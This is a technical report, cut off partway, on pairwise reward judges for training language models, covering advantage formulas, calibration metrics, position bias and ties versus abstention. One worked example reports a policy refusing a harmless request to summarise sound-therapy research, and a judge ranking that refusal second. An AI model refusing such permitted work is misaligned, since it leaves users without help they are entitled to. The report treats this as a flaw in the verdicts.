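# Pairwise reward judges that can abstain: calibration, abstention and the training signal for language models

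## How a judge's comparisons become a policy update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It is used when nobody can write a rule that identifies a good answer, as in summarising an article, giving advice or writing a report. People mark the better answer in each pair, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. In a common variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second language model marks the answers instead. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model whose verdicts become the policy's reward is called the reward judge.

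A reward judge can abstain, giving no verdict on a pair it cannot compare reliably. In this report, "abstention" refers to the judge withholding a verdict, not to the policy answering "I don't know" to a user. This section starts with how an ordinary verdict changes the policy, because the effect of a missing verdict depends on it.

### From preferences to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the classic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. This model is a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number. Finally, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters toward higher scores.

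The usual link between preferences and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It assigns each response a hidden score r and sets

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. To fit a reward model, developers minimise −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs people have marked, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's.

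The formula can also be inverted to get the score difference from the preference probability p, the judge's stated probability that the first response is better. The difference, r_a − r_b, equals the log-odds of p, log(p / (1 − p)). It is called the margin, and a margin of zero means no preference. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference. Preference data therefore cannot determine what a score of 3 means in absolute terms.

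Two other kinds of reward judge don't score each response separately. A pairwise reward model, or preference model, takes both responses as input and returns the margin directly. A language-model judge is an ordinary language model prompted with grading instructions, the user's request and the two responses. It writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. The widely copied template from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, allows three verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or a tie.

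Whether language-model judges or dedicated reward models are more accurate depends on the test. Lambert observes that the judges tend to do worse on reward-model benchmarks. On the hard part of RM-Bench, however, where style favors the worse answer, Xu and colleagues report 78.9% accuracy for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 46.6% for a leading reward model, which is worse than guessing. Reasoning is slower, though. On another benchmark, of 2,985 pairs, judging took 107 seconds with their preference model alone and 1,113 seconds when every pair also went to DeepSeek-R1.

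### Comparative assessment

Comparative assessment means judging two responses to the same prompt against each other instead of scoring each alone. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) introduced the term to the field in *LLM Comparative Assessment* and linked it to an older practice. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone described comparative judgement in 1927, and examiners have since used it to rank exam candidates. Liusie et al. aimed to evaluate text, not to train on the results.

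In one study, researchers asked small open models which of two summaries was, for example, more consistent with a passage. They calculated the preference probability for the first summary by dividing the probability the model gave to the words "Summary A" by the sum of its probabilities for "Summary A" and "Summary B". If an interface returns only text, one can instead sample the answer several times and use the fraction that favor the first summary. The first summary wins if its preference probability is above 0.5, and each summary's final score is the share of its comparisons that it won.

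The summaries came from SummEval, which has 100 passages, 16 machine-written summaries of each, and human ratings of every summary. When FlanT5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, scored summaries one at a time, its rank correlation with the human ratings was between 0.04 and 0.20, depending on the quality being rated. When they compared summaries instead, most models of that size or larger reached 0.30 to 0.50. ChatGPT, a far larger model, reached 0.38 to 0.45 by scoring summaries one at a time. The experiment shows that using comparisons brings a weak judge much closer to human ratings, but it doesn't establish how much they help a strong one.

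The case for training with comparisons is strongest where no program can check the answer. A mathematics problem with a known solution needs no judge, but a long research report can take many acceptable forms. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tournament-GRPO* that a judge scoring such reports on an absolute scale has trouble keeping that scale steady across prompts and stages of training, so the same score may stand for different levels of quality. Safety raises a similar problem. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained models that use software tools over many steps, where correct labels for each action are rarely available. An absolute score would have required a written standard of safe conduct for very different tasks. Their judge only had to choose which of two complete runs was safer and more appropriate. In their ablation, this reward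 beat a single-run verdict of "appropriate" or "inappropriate" on most safety measures.

Pairwise rewards have outperformed single-response scores in training, but not in every setting. Yang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on research questions, with eight responses per question, and changed only how the judge's feedback became a reward. After one pass through the data, comparing all pairs gave 46.25 points on Deep Research Bench, against 42.79 for the best of five methods that score responses singly. After the second pass, the best single-score method reached 50.71 and comparing all pairs reached 50.57, so comparing all pairs brought faster progress but not a higher final score. They also tested repeated knockout tournaments, in which the judge compares responses in groups of two or four and the winners advance. The best of ten tournament settings scored 55.09 after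 the second pass, and the worst scored 46.04. The same 72-billion-parameter model was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the scores partly measure how well each policy had adapted to that judge.

Comparing responses in pairs takes more computation than scoring them individually. K responses need K scores but form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. Judges often favour one position in the prompt (position bias), so careful users ask about each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a single-response judge on the same hardware, and gave up larger experiments for that reason.

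Several methods can reduce the number of judge calls. Agarwal and colleagues put each pair to the judge once, in random order, which makes six calls for a group of four. Yang and colleagues use tournaments, in which one round-by-round elimination of eight responses in pairs takes seven comparisons instead of 28, though each repeat adds another seven. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) treats each preference probability as evidence about a difference in score. With many candidates, this method could recover scores similar in quality to those from the full set of comparisons using as few as 2% of them, but groups of four or eight have far fewer comparisons to cut.

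### Why differences are enough

The step from rewards to parameters uses a policy gradient. For a prompt x, the policy π generates a response y, and the optimiser moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(y | x).

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more probable. The first factor, A, is the advantage. Its size sets how far the update moves along that direction, and its sign sets whether the response becomes more probable (positive) or less probable (negative). An advantage of zero leaves the probability unchanged. In the methods below, every token of a response receives the same advantage.

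One could use the reward itself as the advantage. If all rewards happened to be positive, however, the update would push up every sampled response, good or bad, and the useful signal would sit in small differences between large pushes. Optimisers therefore subtract a baseline. Any baseline that does not depend on the response in question leaves the expected update unchanged and can reduce its noise. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples K responses to the same prompt and takes as the baseline for each one the average reward of the others:

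A_i = r_i − [1/(K − 1)] × (sum of r_j over all j ≠ i).

The sum has K − 1 terms. The reward r_i is also the average of K − 1 copies of itself, so one copy can go inside the sum next to each r_j:

A_i = [1/(K − 1)] × (sum of (r_i − r_j) over all j ≠ i).

The advantage of a response is thus its average lead over the other responses in the group, so it depends only on the differences r_i − r_j. If a judge can supply these differences, the rewards themselves are not needed. Comparisons determine the scores for one prompt only up to an additive constant, which cancels out of the differences and so does not affect the update.

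Xu and colleagues build on this identity. Their preference model returns a margin for each pair of responses, and a response's advantage is its average margin against the responses it is compared with. When a language-model judge decides the pair instead, they set the margin to the log-odds of a probability close to 1 for a win, the negative of that number for a loss, and zero for a tie.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning, also compares each response with its group, but subtracts the mean over all K responses and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

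A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. Lambert shows that this difference, multiplied by K/(K − 1), is the leave-one-out advantage, where K is the number of responses in the group. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives groups with closely spaced rewards the same overall weight as groups with widely spaced ones. Small differences in reward can therefore produce advantages as large as those from big differences. GRPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of responses, but that limit is not part of the advantage calculation.

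### A group of four responses

GRPO expects one reward per response, and a judge that compares pairs returns one verdict per pair. The usual bridge is the win-share reward. A response gets 1 for each comparison it wins, one half for each tie and 0 for each loss, and its reward is the total divided by the number of comparisons, K − 1. Liu and colleagues use this average without ties; Agarwal and colleagues include ties and keep the undivided total, which for four responses runs from 0 to 3. Every pair hands out exactly one point, so with every pair decided the average win share is always one half. (Liu and colleagues give the average as zero, which does not fit their own formula. The slip is harmless, since GRPO subtracts the mean anyway.)

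Suppose the policy produces four responses, A, B, C and D, to one prompt. The judge decides all six pairs, and its verdicts consistently rank the responses A, B, C, D from best to worst. Their win shares are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with a mean of 1/2. The squared distances from the mean are 1/4, 1/36, 1/36 and 1/4, which average 5/36, so the standard deviation is about 0.373.

| Response | Wins | Win share | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
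|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +2/3 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | +2/9 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | −2/9 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −2/3 | −1.34 |

The update raises the probability of A a lot and that of B a little, and lowers those of D and C by matching amounts, respectively. The verdicts can also go directly into the leave-one-out formula, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss replacing each r_i − r_j. The advantages are then +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1. These are 1.5 times as large as before, but their proportions are the same because every pair has a verdict.

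A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no single ranking fits its verdicts. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, scores can represent a set of pairwise preferences if and only if the set has no such cycle. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) argues that because a reward model learns a single ranking, it is poorly equipped for the inconsistent verdicts of noisy judges.

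*Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in 5–9% of evaluations across leading judge models. Under its noise model, it attributes most of them to random error. Cycles can also arise when preferences are pooled. Three people who each rank the options consistently can produce a cycle when they vote on each pair, so a judge fitted to the pooled preferences of many people could reproduce a cycle without making an error.

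Win shares still give a usable reward when a cycle occurs, but they lose some information. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, their shares are 2/3 each and D's is 0. The GRPO advantages are then +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for D, so the update strongly discourages D and treats the others alike. Agarwal and colleagues report a milder case from their own training, in which a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. The run that read the available file beat the run that refused the request, and the refusal beat a general answer written without the file, yet the judge called the general answer and the file-based one a tie. The totals still gave a clear ranking, with 2.5 points for the file-based run, 2 for the refusal, 1 for the general answer and 0.5 for a fourth run, also written without the file. Adding up verdicts removes the inconsistency but cannot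 correct a bad verdict, and here the refusal came second even though the request was harmless.

Even a complete and consistent set of verdicts leaves out how sure the judge was. Any strict order of four responses yields the same four advantages, whether A is far better than D or the judge only slightly favored the winner of every pair. Replacing each win with the judge's preference probability does not by itself restore the difference under GRPO. If the judge gives the better response 51% in all six comparisons, the shares all fall between 0.49 and 0.51. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to their spread, so the advantages are still +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The leave-one-out advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation, so A's advantage falls from 0.67 to about 0.013.

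## What it means for a comparison to be calibrated, and how to get there

Under the leave-one-out advantage, a judge that gives every winner 51% moves the policy far less than a judge that gives every winner 99%. The difference only helps training if the percentages are accurate. A judge is calibrated when they match how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Let p be the preference probability, and let z equal 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. A calibrated judge satisfies

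P(z = 1 | p) = p

for every value of p that it gives.

The definition assumes that each pair has a correct answer z. For open-ended writing, that answer has to come from people, who often disagree, so a calibrated judge's confidence depends on whose answers the test uses.

### Whose preference counts as correct

Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and that a judge estimates this share exactly. If the judge is predicting an outcome z, it should assign A a probability of 0.6 when z is the label of one randomly chosen annotator, but 1 when z is the majority's preference. One can also drop z and require the judge's output to match the share of people who prefer A, which is again 0.6.

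The correct probability for this pair is the same whether the judge is compared with single labels or with shares, but matching the shares is harder. Suppose half the pairs in a set split 90/10 for the first response and the other half split 30/70. A judge that outputs 0.6 for every pair is calibrated against single labels, because the first response wins 60% of them overall, but its output is off from the share by 0.3 on every pair.

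The majority label may come from only a few people. If three annotators from the 60/40 population vote, A wins 65% of the time, compared with 68% for five annotators and about 98% for 101. So the confidence a calibrated judge should report depends on how many people labelled each pair, even when the responses and the public's opinion of them stay the same.

Published tests differ in how they handle ties and disagreement between annotators. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) removed ties and counted a verdict as correct if it matched the human-preferred response. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used two standards for MT-Bench, which has several human judgements per pair. It computed accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs where the annotators were unanimous, and squared error on all pairs against the average label. A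 judge that gives a probability of 0.6 on contested pairs does well on the squared-error test, but the accuracy test leaves those pairs out.

Disagreement between annotators also limits how confident a judge should be. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 73% agreement between annotators on general instruction tasks. If annotators choose independently, no judge can be expected to match a single annotator's label more than about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A judge whose confidence averages 95% on such data is therefore overconfident when measured against single labels.

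For training, the most useful target is the share of people who prefer one response over the other. A judge that matches this share gives a contested pair a small margin and a clear pair a large one, since the log-odds of 0.6 is 0.41 and the log-odds of 0.99 is 4.6. A judge calibrated to the majority would push the policy equally hard toward the preferred response in both pairs.

### Measuring calibration

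Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure. A verdict's confidence is the probability the judge gives to the response it picks, which lies between 0.5 and 1. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − z)² over all comparisons.

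Suppose a judge makes twenty comparisons. It gives ten verdicts with confidence 0.9, of which eight are right, and ten with confidence 0.6, of which five are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.10. In the 0.9 group, the squared error is 0.01 for each right verdict and 0.81 for each wrong one, for a total of 1.70. In the 0.6 group, it is 0.16 for each right verdict and 0.36 for each wrong one, for a total of 2.60. The Brier score is therefore 4.30 / 20 = 0.215.

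Suppose another judge also gets thirteen of the twenty right but reports 0.65 every time. Its ECE is zero, but its Brier score is 0.228, slightly worse than 0.215, because its constant confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts to trust. ECE measures only calibration, whereas the Brier score also rewards a judge for giving correct verdicts higher confidence than wrong ones.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the first response wins with probability q, the expected score for reporting p is

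q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. On the 60/40 pair, reporting 0.6 costs 0.24 on average, reporting 0.5 costs 0.25, and reporting 1 costs 0.40. False certainty is therefore much more expensive than admitting no preference. Accuracy provides no such incentive, since any p above 0.5 earns the same credit.

Preference datasets usually list the winner first, which can distort the calculated calibration error. Suppose a judge gives the listed winner a probability of 0.8 in eight pairs and 0.2 in the other two. All ten verdicts have 80% confidence and eight are right, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. But if every winner goes into the test as the first response, z is always 1. The first response then wins every comparison in both the 0.8 and 0.2 bins, and the calculated error is 0.32.

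Shen and colleagues solve this by entering each pair twice, once with the winner first and z = 1 and once with the loser first and z = 0. The 0.8 bin then holds eight wins and two losses, the 0.2 bin holds two wins and eight losses, and the error is zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, uses the same doubled set on the grounds that a preference has no natural "positive" class: "A beats B with probability 0.8" and "B beats A with probability 0.2" are the same prediction, so both must count in the bins. Using only the confidence of the chosen response gives the same total error but shows only the upper half of the range.

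If a reward model scores responses separately and gives probability p that response A is better than response B, the probability that B is better is 1 − p. A prompted language-model judge must be queried again with the responses swapped, and the two probabilities may not add up to 1.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever the absolute confidence levels. It is commonly measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance. In the twenty-comparison example, the judge with two confidence levels has an AUROC of 0.66, while the judge that always reports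 0.65 has a lower ECE but an AUROC of 0.5.

The same thing happens with real judges. Badshah and colleagues compared several confidence measures on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from each of three benchmarks. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on MT-Bench were:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.239 | 0.658 |
| Stated confidence | 0.146 | 0.497 |
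| Simulated annotators | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| Two-order average | 0.143 | 0.685 |

Stated confidence, the number the judge outputs when prompted for its confidence, has a much lower calibration error (ECE) than token probability, but it is no better than chance at identifying errors. A constant score could produce this result. The judge is right 73% of the time, so if it reported 0.88 on every pair, its ECE would be about 0.15 and its AUROC 0.5. Token probability ranks verdicts somewhat informatively, but its values are far from the judge's accuracy. If they are too high throughout, its ECE of 0.239 implies an average confidence of about 0.97.

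The pattern holds across all four judge models and three benchmarks in the study. The AUROC of stated confidence is between 0.45 and 0.50 in all twelve combinations. The two-order average beats token probability on both measures in all twelve, though for Llama-3.1-70B it gains less than 0.01 in AUROC. In Badshah and colleagues' figures, the two-order average is better calibrated than stated confidence in only five of the twelve combinations, although they describe it as better in most. Stated confidence has the lower ECE on every benchmark for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and for the Llama model.

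Discrimination is harder to repair than calibration. If a judge's confidence is too high but tends to be higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, it can be rescaled. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, rescaling can do no better than replace it with the judge's average accuracy. A rule that keeps only the most confident verdicts relies on their ordering alone, whereas a policy update whose size is set by the margin also depends on the confidence values being accurate.

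### Where the confidence comes from

Token probability is the model's probability for one answer divided by its total probability for both. Of the sources of confidence estimates, it needs the least computation, because it takes a single pass and no extra text. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide.

Stated confidence works with any interface. *SCOPE* prompted judges for a number between 0.0 (a total guess) and 1.0 (absolute certainty) and used it directly as the probability of being right. But a guess between two responses is right half the time, so a judge that followed the instruction literally would report 0 for a guess and look badly underconfident. The calibration errors of stated confidence therefore depend partly on the prompt's wording. The AUROC doesn't have this problem, since it uses only the order of the numbers.

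Repeated sampling estimates the judge's confidence in the first response as the share of sampled answers that favor it. This method also needs only text, but the estimate is coarse. If the judge picks the first response 70% of the time, the share in ten samples has a standard error of about 0.14. More samples reduce that noise, but a judge that makes the same error every time still appears fully confident.

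The simulated annotators method varies the example judgements in the prompt to imitate different people deciding. In the version that Badshah and colleagues tested, the judge answers five times, each time seeing a different set of five examples from a pool of 50. The confidence is the share of answers that agree with the majority, so it can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With the 7B judge, the method was as well calibrated as the two-order average on one benchmark. Its AUROC was lower than the two-order average's in all six comparisons, by 0.055 to 0.18, and it needs five passes instead of two.

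Trained reward models can estimate uncertainty differently, by scoring each response with several slightly different copies of the scoring layer. The spread of these scores shows how well the training data determine the response's score. *RewardUQ* turns the spread into an interval around each score, then uses the intervals to calculate a range for the probability that one response is preferred. Suppose response A scores 2 ± 0.4 and response B scores 1 ± 0.4. The central difference of 1 gives A a probability of 0.73, while the smallest plausible difference, 0.2, gives 0.55 and the largest, 1.8, gives 0.86. The whole range favors A, so the model counts as confident. This happens exactly when the two score intervals don't overlap.

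The study compares four ways of producing the intervals: ensembles of small scoring layers, ensembles of lightly retrained models, random dropout, and a Bayesian linear layer, whose uncertainty grows for responses unlike the training data. None was consistently best, and the starting model mattered more. The two methods that leave the underlying language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained to predict preferences. For the two Qwen3 models whose calibration the study examined in detail, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. This is partly because the study excluded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data.

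### Position bias and the two-order query

The order in which a language-model judge reads two responses can change its verdict. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four open models of three to eight billion parameters which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, showing each pair in both orders. The two verdicts contradicted each other in 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. In about three quarters of these pairs, the model's token confidence was above 0.95 both times.

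When the two verdicts agreed, they matched the human grades in 85% to 93% of cases. Even in those cases, token confidence barely distinguished correct verdicts from wrong ones. On one dataset, Llama-3.2-3B's confidence averaged 0.981 when its verdict was correct and 0.978 when it was wrong. Asking these small models twice therefore identifies unreliable comparisons that a single confidence value misses.

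A two-order query can also correct the probability, if the bias has a simple form. Let m be the margin the judge would give A over B without any position effect, and let b be the amount it adds to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The log-odds in favor of A are

m + b when A comes first, and m − b when A comes second.

The two log-odds sum to 2m, so their average is m and the bias b cancels. If m = 0.5 and b = 2, the log-odds are 2.5 with A first and −1.5 with A second, so the judge gives A probabilities of 92% and 18%. The average log-odds are 0.5, which corresponds to 62%. The bias cancels exactly only if b is the same in both prompts. If the preference for the first position is b₁ when A is first and b₂ when A is second, an error of (b₁ − b₂)/2 remains.

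Bidirectional Preference Entropy, the method behind the two-order average in the *SCOPE* results, averages the probabilities instead:

p̄ = (p_forward + p_reverse) / 2,

where both terms are the probability that A is better. It then computes the entropy

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)],

which is 0 when p̄ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when p̄ is 0.5. For the pair above, p̄ = (0.92 + 0.18)/2 = 0.55 and s = 0.69, almost the maximum. If the judge had given A 95% in both orders, s would be 0.20. SCOPE accepts a verdict when s is below a threshold and abstains otherwise.

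Since s depends only on p̄, the entropy ranks comparisons exactly as the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄ does, so the improvement comes from the second query rather than the entropy formula. The score also doesn't show why p̄ is near 0.5. Entropy is at its maximum both when a judge gives A 50% in each order, finding no difference between the responses, and when it gives A 99% in one order and 1% in the other, responding to position alone.

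If position adds a constant to the log-odds, averaging probabilities picks the same winner as averaging log-odds, but with lower confidence, here 55% instead of 62%. The lower confidence can be useful when the judge is overconfident. Suppose a judge gives A 99.9% in one order and 10% in the other. Averaging the log-odds yields 91%, because the extreme answer dominates the sum, while averaging the probabilities yields 55%. Averaging log-odds is better if the bias is constant and the individual probabilities are reasonable, but averaging probabilities is safer if the judge is often certain and wrong.

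It is better to combine the judge's answers from the two orders before reducing each to a verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which could choose either response or a tie. When they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7%, with half credit for ties. When they averaged the distributions first and then took the most likely verdict, it was 73.1%. The two methods differ only when the orders disagree, so even contradictory answers contain usable information about which preference was stronger. But taking the most likely verdict from the averaged distribution raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because it turned uncertain comparisons into firm verdicts. Averaging the two orders' mean preferences gave the lowest error, 0.207, and slightly higher accuracy.

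For judges that may declare a tie, *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probability of each outcome (a win for A, a loss for A or a tie) over the two presentation orders and chooses the outcome with the largest total. The baseline recorded a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders differed. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the framework reduced the share of response sets containing a cycle or contradictory ties from 15.22% to 4.40%. More consistent verdicts are easier to turn into a ranking, though consistency alone doesn't make the probabilities calibrated.

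Comparing responses in a ring balances their positions with fewer calls than judging every pair twice. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, used this method to train a policy for English and Indian languages, with sixteen responses per prompt. The judge compares each response with its neighbour, so every response appears once in first position and once in second. In log-odds, each response gains b from one comparison and loses b in the other. This takes sixteen calls, compared with 120 for all pairs in one order and 240 in both. The gain and loss cancel in a response's total but not in any single verdict, so the method doesn't show which comparisons depended on position.

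### Confidence after a chain of thought

Many judges write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this makes the verdict probabilities more extreme. They measured the standard deviation of the judge's verdict distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's average was 0.114 when it answered immediately and 0.012 after reasoning. On RewardBench it fell from 0.065 to 0.002, which leaves almost all the probability on one verdict. Llama-3.1-8B's distributions also narrowed but remained much wider than GPT-4o's.

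A likely reason is that the reasoning the judge has written already favors one response by the time it gives its verdict. The token probability then reflects only how clearly that reasoning points to A or B, not whether another chain of reasoning would have reached the opposite conclusion. Averaging the verdict probabilities over several independently sampled chains would include that uncertainty, but it would require more calls. The experiment used one chain per query.

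Reasoning sometimes reduced squared error even though it sharpened the distributions. For GPT-4o, squared error in pairwise ranking was always lowest without reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two responses with no tie option, reasoning reduced squared error from 0.214 to 0.187 on RewardBench and raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%. On MT-Bench, squared error fell from 0.135 to 0.126 and accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80.0%. Squared error combines calibration and discrimination, so it can fall when a weaker judge's verdicts improve enough to outweigh its excess confidence.

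The judges in this experiment were 2024 models prompted for a brief explanation. Models trained to reason at length could behave differently, because that training changes both how they reach a verdict and how firmly they state it. It is safest to assume that confidence measured without reasoning doesn't carry over to the same judge with reasoning, and to test the calibration of each configuration separately.

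### Rescaling and training for calibration

If a judge's confidence is in a useful order but at the wrong level, a small set of labelled comparisons can correct it afterwards. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the margin by one number T and converts it back:

p_new = sigmoid(margin / T).

One chooses the T that minimises log loss (defined below) or Brier score on the labelled pairs. If a judge reports 0.97 but is right 73% of the time, its margin is 3.5 when it should be 1.0, so T should be about 3.5. Dividing every margin by the same positive number doesn't change which response wins or how the verdicts rank by confidence, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same. It also preserves the symmetry between A and B, because a margin of zero stays zero.

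In the twenty-comparison example, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.5 lowers the ECE from 0.10 to zero and the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.205. This correction uses a separate value for each confidence level, which is more flexible than a single T but needs more labels. Both kinds of correction are reliable only for comparisons similar to those used to fit them.

Training can also aim at calibration directly. The Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section, also called log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the preferred response. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data a flexible enough reward model would learn the true share of people who prefer each response. But real datasets are finite and often have only one label per pair. If 60% of people prefer A and the pair's only label is A, the loss on that pair keeps falling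 as the model's probability for A rises past 60% towards 100%.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues fits this explanation. When they deliberately reversed 30% of the training labels, the ECE of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Across four base models, accuracy on that dataset after the reversal stayed at 93% to 95% of its peak. The contradictory labels pulled the probabilities toward 0.5 and removed some of the overconfidence. Adding errors is a crude remedy, but the result shows that treating labels as certain contributes to the model's overconfidence. Labels that record the share of annotators who preferred each response would address the same problem without discarding information.

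A judge that writes its verdict as text can learn by reinforcement learning, but a reward of 1 for each correct verdict gives it no incentive to report its confidence honestly. Rewarding the judge with the probability it assigned to the correct response does not fix this, because that reward is not a proper scoring rule. On the 60/40 pair, if the judge assigns probability p to the more likely response, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. Subtracting the squared error (p − z)² from the correctness reward, where z is 1 if the more likely response is correct and 0 otherwise, makes 0.6 the best report.

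*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) represents uncertainty in the reward model's output by giving each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The preference probability is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. If A is equally likely to be a 7 or an 8, and B a 6 or a 7, then A is rated higher with probability 0.75 and the two tie with probability 0.25. Training maximises this preference probability for the responses people chose. A second version also uses labels that call each response bad, normal or good, and trains the model to rate them 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively.

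On RewardBench, the expected calibration error was 26.72% for the original Qwen-2.5-32B, 10.62% after training on preferences and 5.18% with the quality labels added. Accuracy rose from 69.56% to 81.04% and then to 90.90%. These calibration errors are for predictions of the three quality levels, not of which of two responses is better. The last step also trained the model on the same kind of label used in the test. So this is good evidence that training can calibrate absolute ratings, but only indirect evidence about pairwise probabilities.

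The judge that Raj and colleagues used for their Indic-first model is a case of reinforcement learning with a calibration penalty. The judge, with 26 billion parameters, reasons about two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks one above the other. A ranking on the correct side earns 4 points. From this the reward subtracts

1.2 × H(ranking error) + 0.6 × [H(first score's error) + H(second score's error)],

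where H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. Under the usual definition, a judge that picks the right side but misses the target ranking by one step, with both scores correct, keeps 3.4 of its 4 points. With a two-step error, it keeps 1.75. An unreadable verdict costs 8 points.

The penalty also preserved the training signal. In 78% of groups, all the judge's sampled verdicts chose the same side, so rewarding only the correct side would have given them equal rewards and zero advantage. The penalty still separated precise verdicts from imprecise ones. Raj et al. did not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, because this would have inflated those small differences, as the previous section described for GRPO.

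The resulting judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, which measures accuracy, against 87.3 for a model with 235 billion parameters. Most of the lead came from the hard part of the benchmark. The penalty trains the judge to reproduce target scores, but doesn't compare the judge's confidence with how often it is right. Another language model produced the target scores for the Indic data, which made up 72% of the training examples, and the developers had not validated the judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages. During training, a further reward term for balanced rankings cut the distance between the judge's distribution of rankings and the target distribution from 0.327 to 0.083, without lowering accuracy. A judge could match that distribution and still be poorly calibrated if it gave its strongest rankings to the wrong pairs.

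## Ties, ignorance and abstention are different verdicts

A calibrated judge can report a preference probability of 0.5 because the two responses are equally good, because people disagree about which is better, because the judge cannot evaluate them, or because each is better on a different criterion. A tie is a verdict that the responses are equally good, while an abstention makes no claim about their quality. A judge that declares a tie on a pair it cannot evaluate may treat a good and a bad answer as equal, and one that abstains on equally good answers may send them to a stronger judge unnecessarily.

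### Four pairs without a clear winner

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) includes a question on whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both responses to it say yes and give the same evidence, but one then repeats its source sentences in a block of citations. The two are tied on content, and a stronger judge would reach the same verdict.

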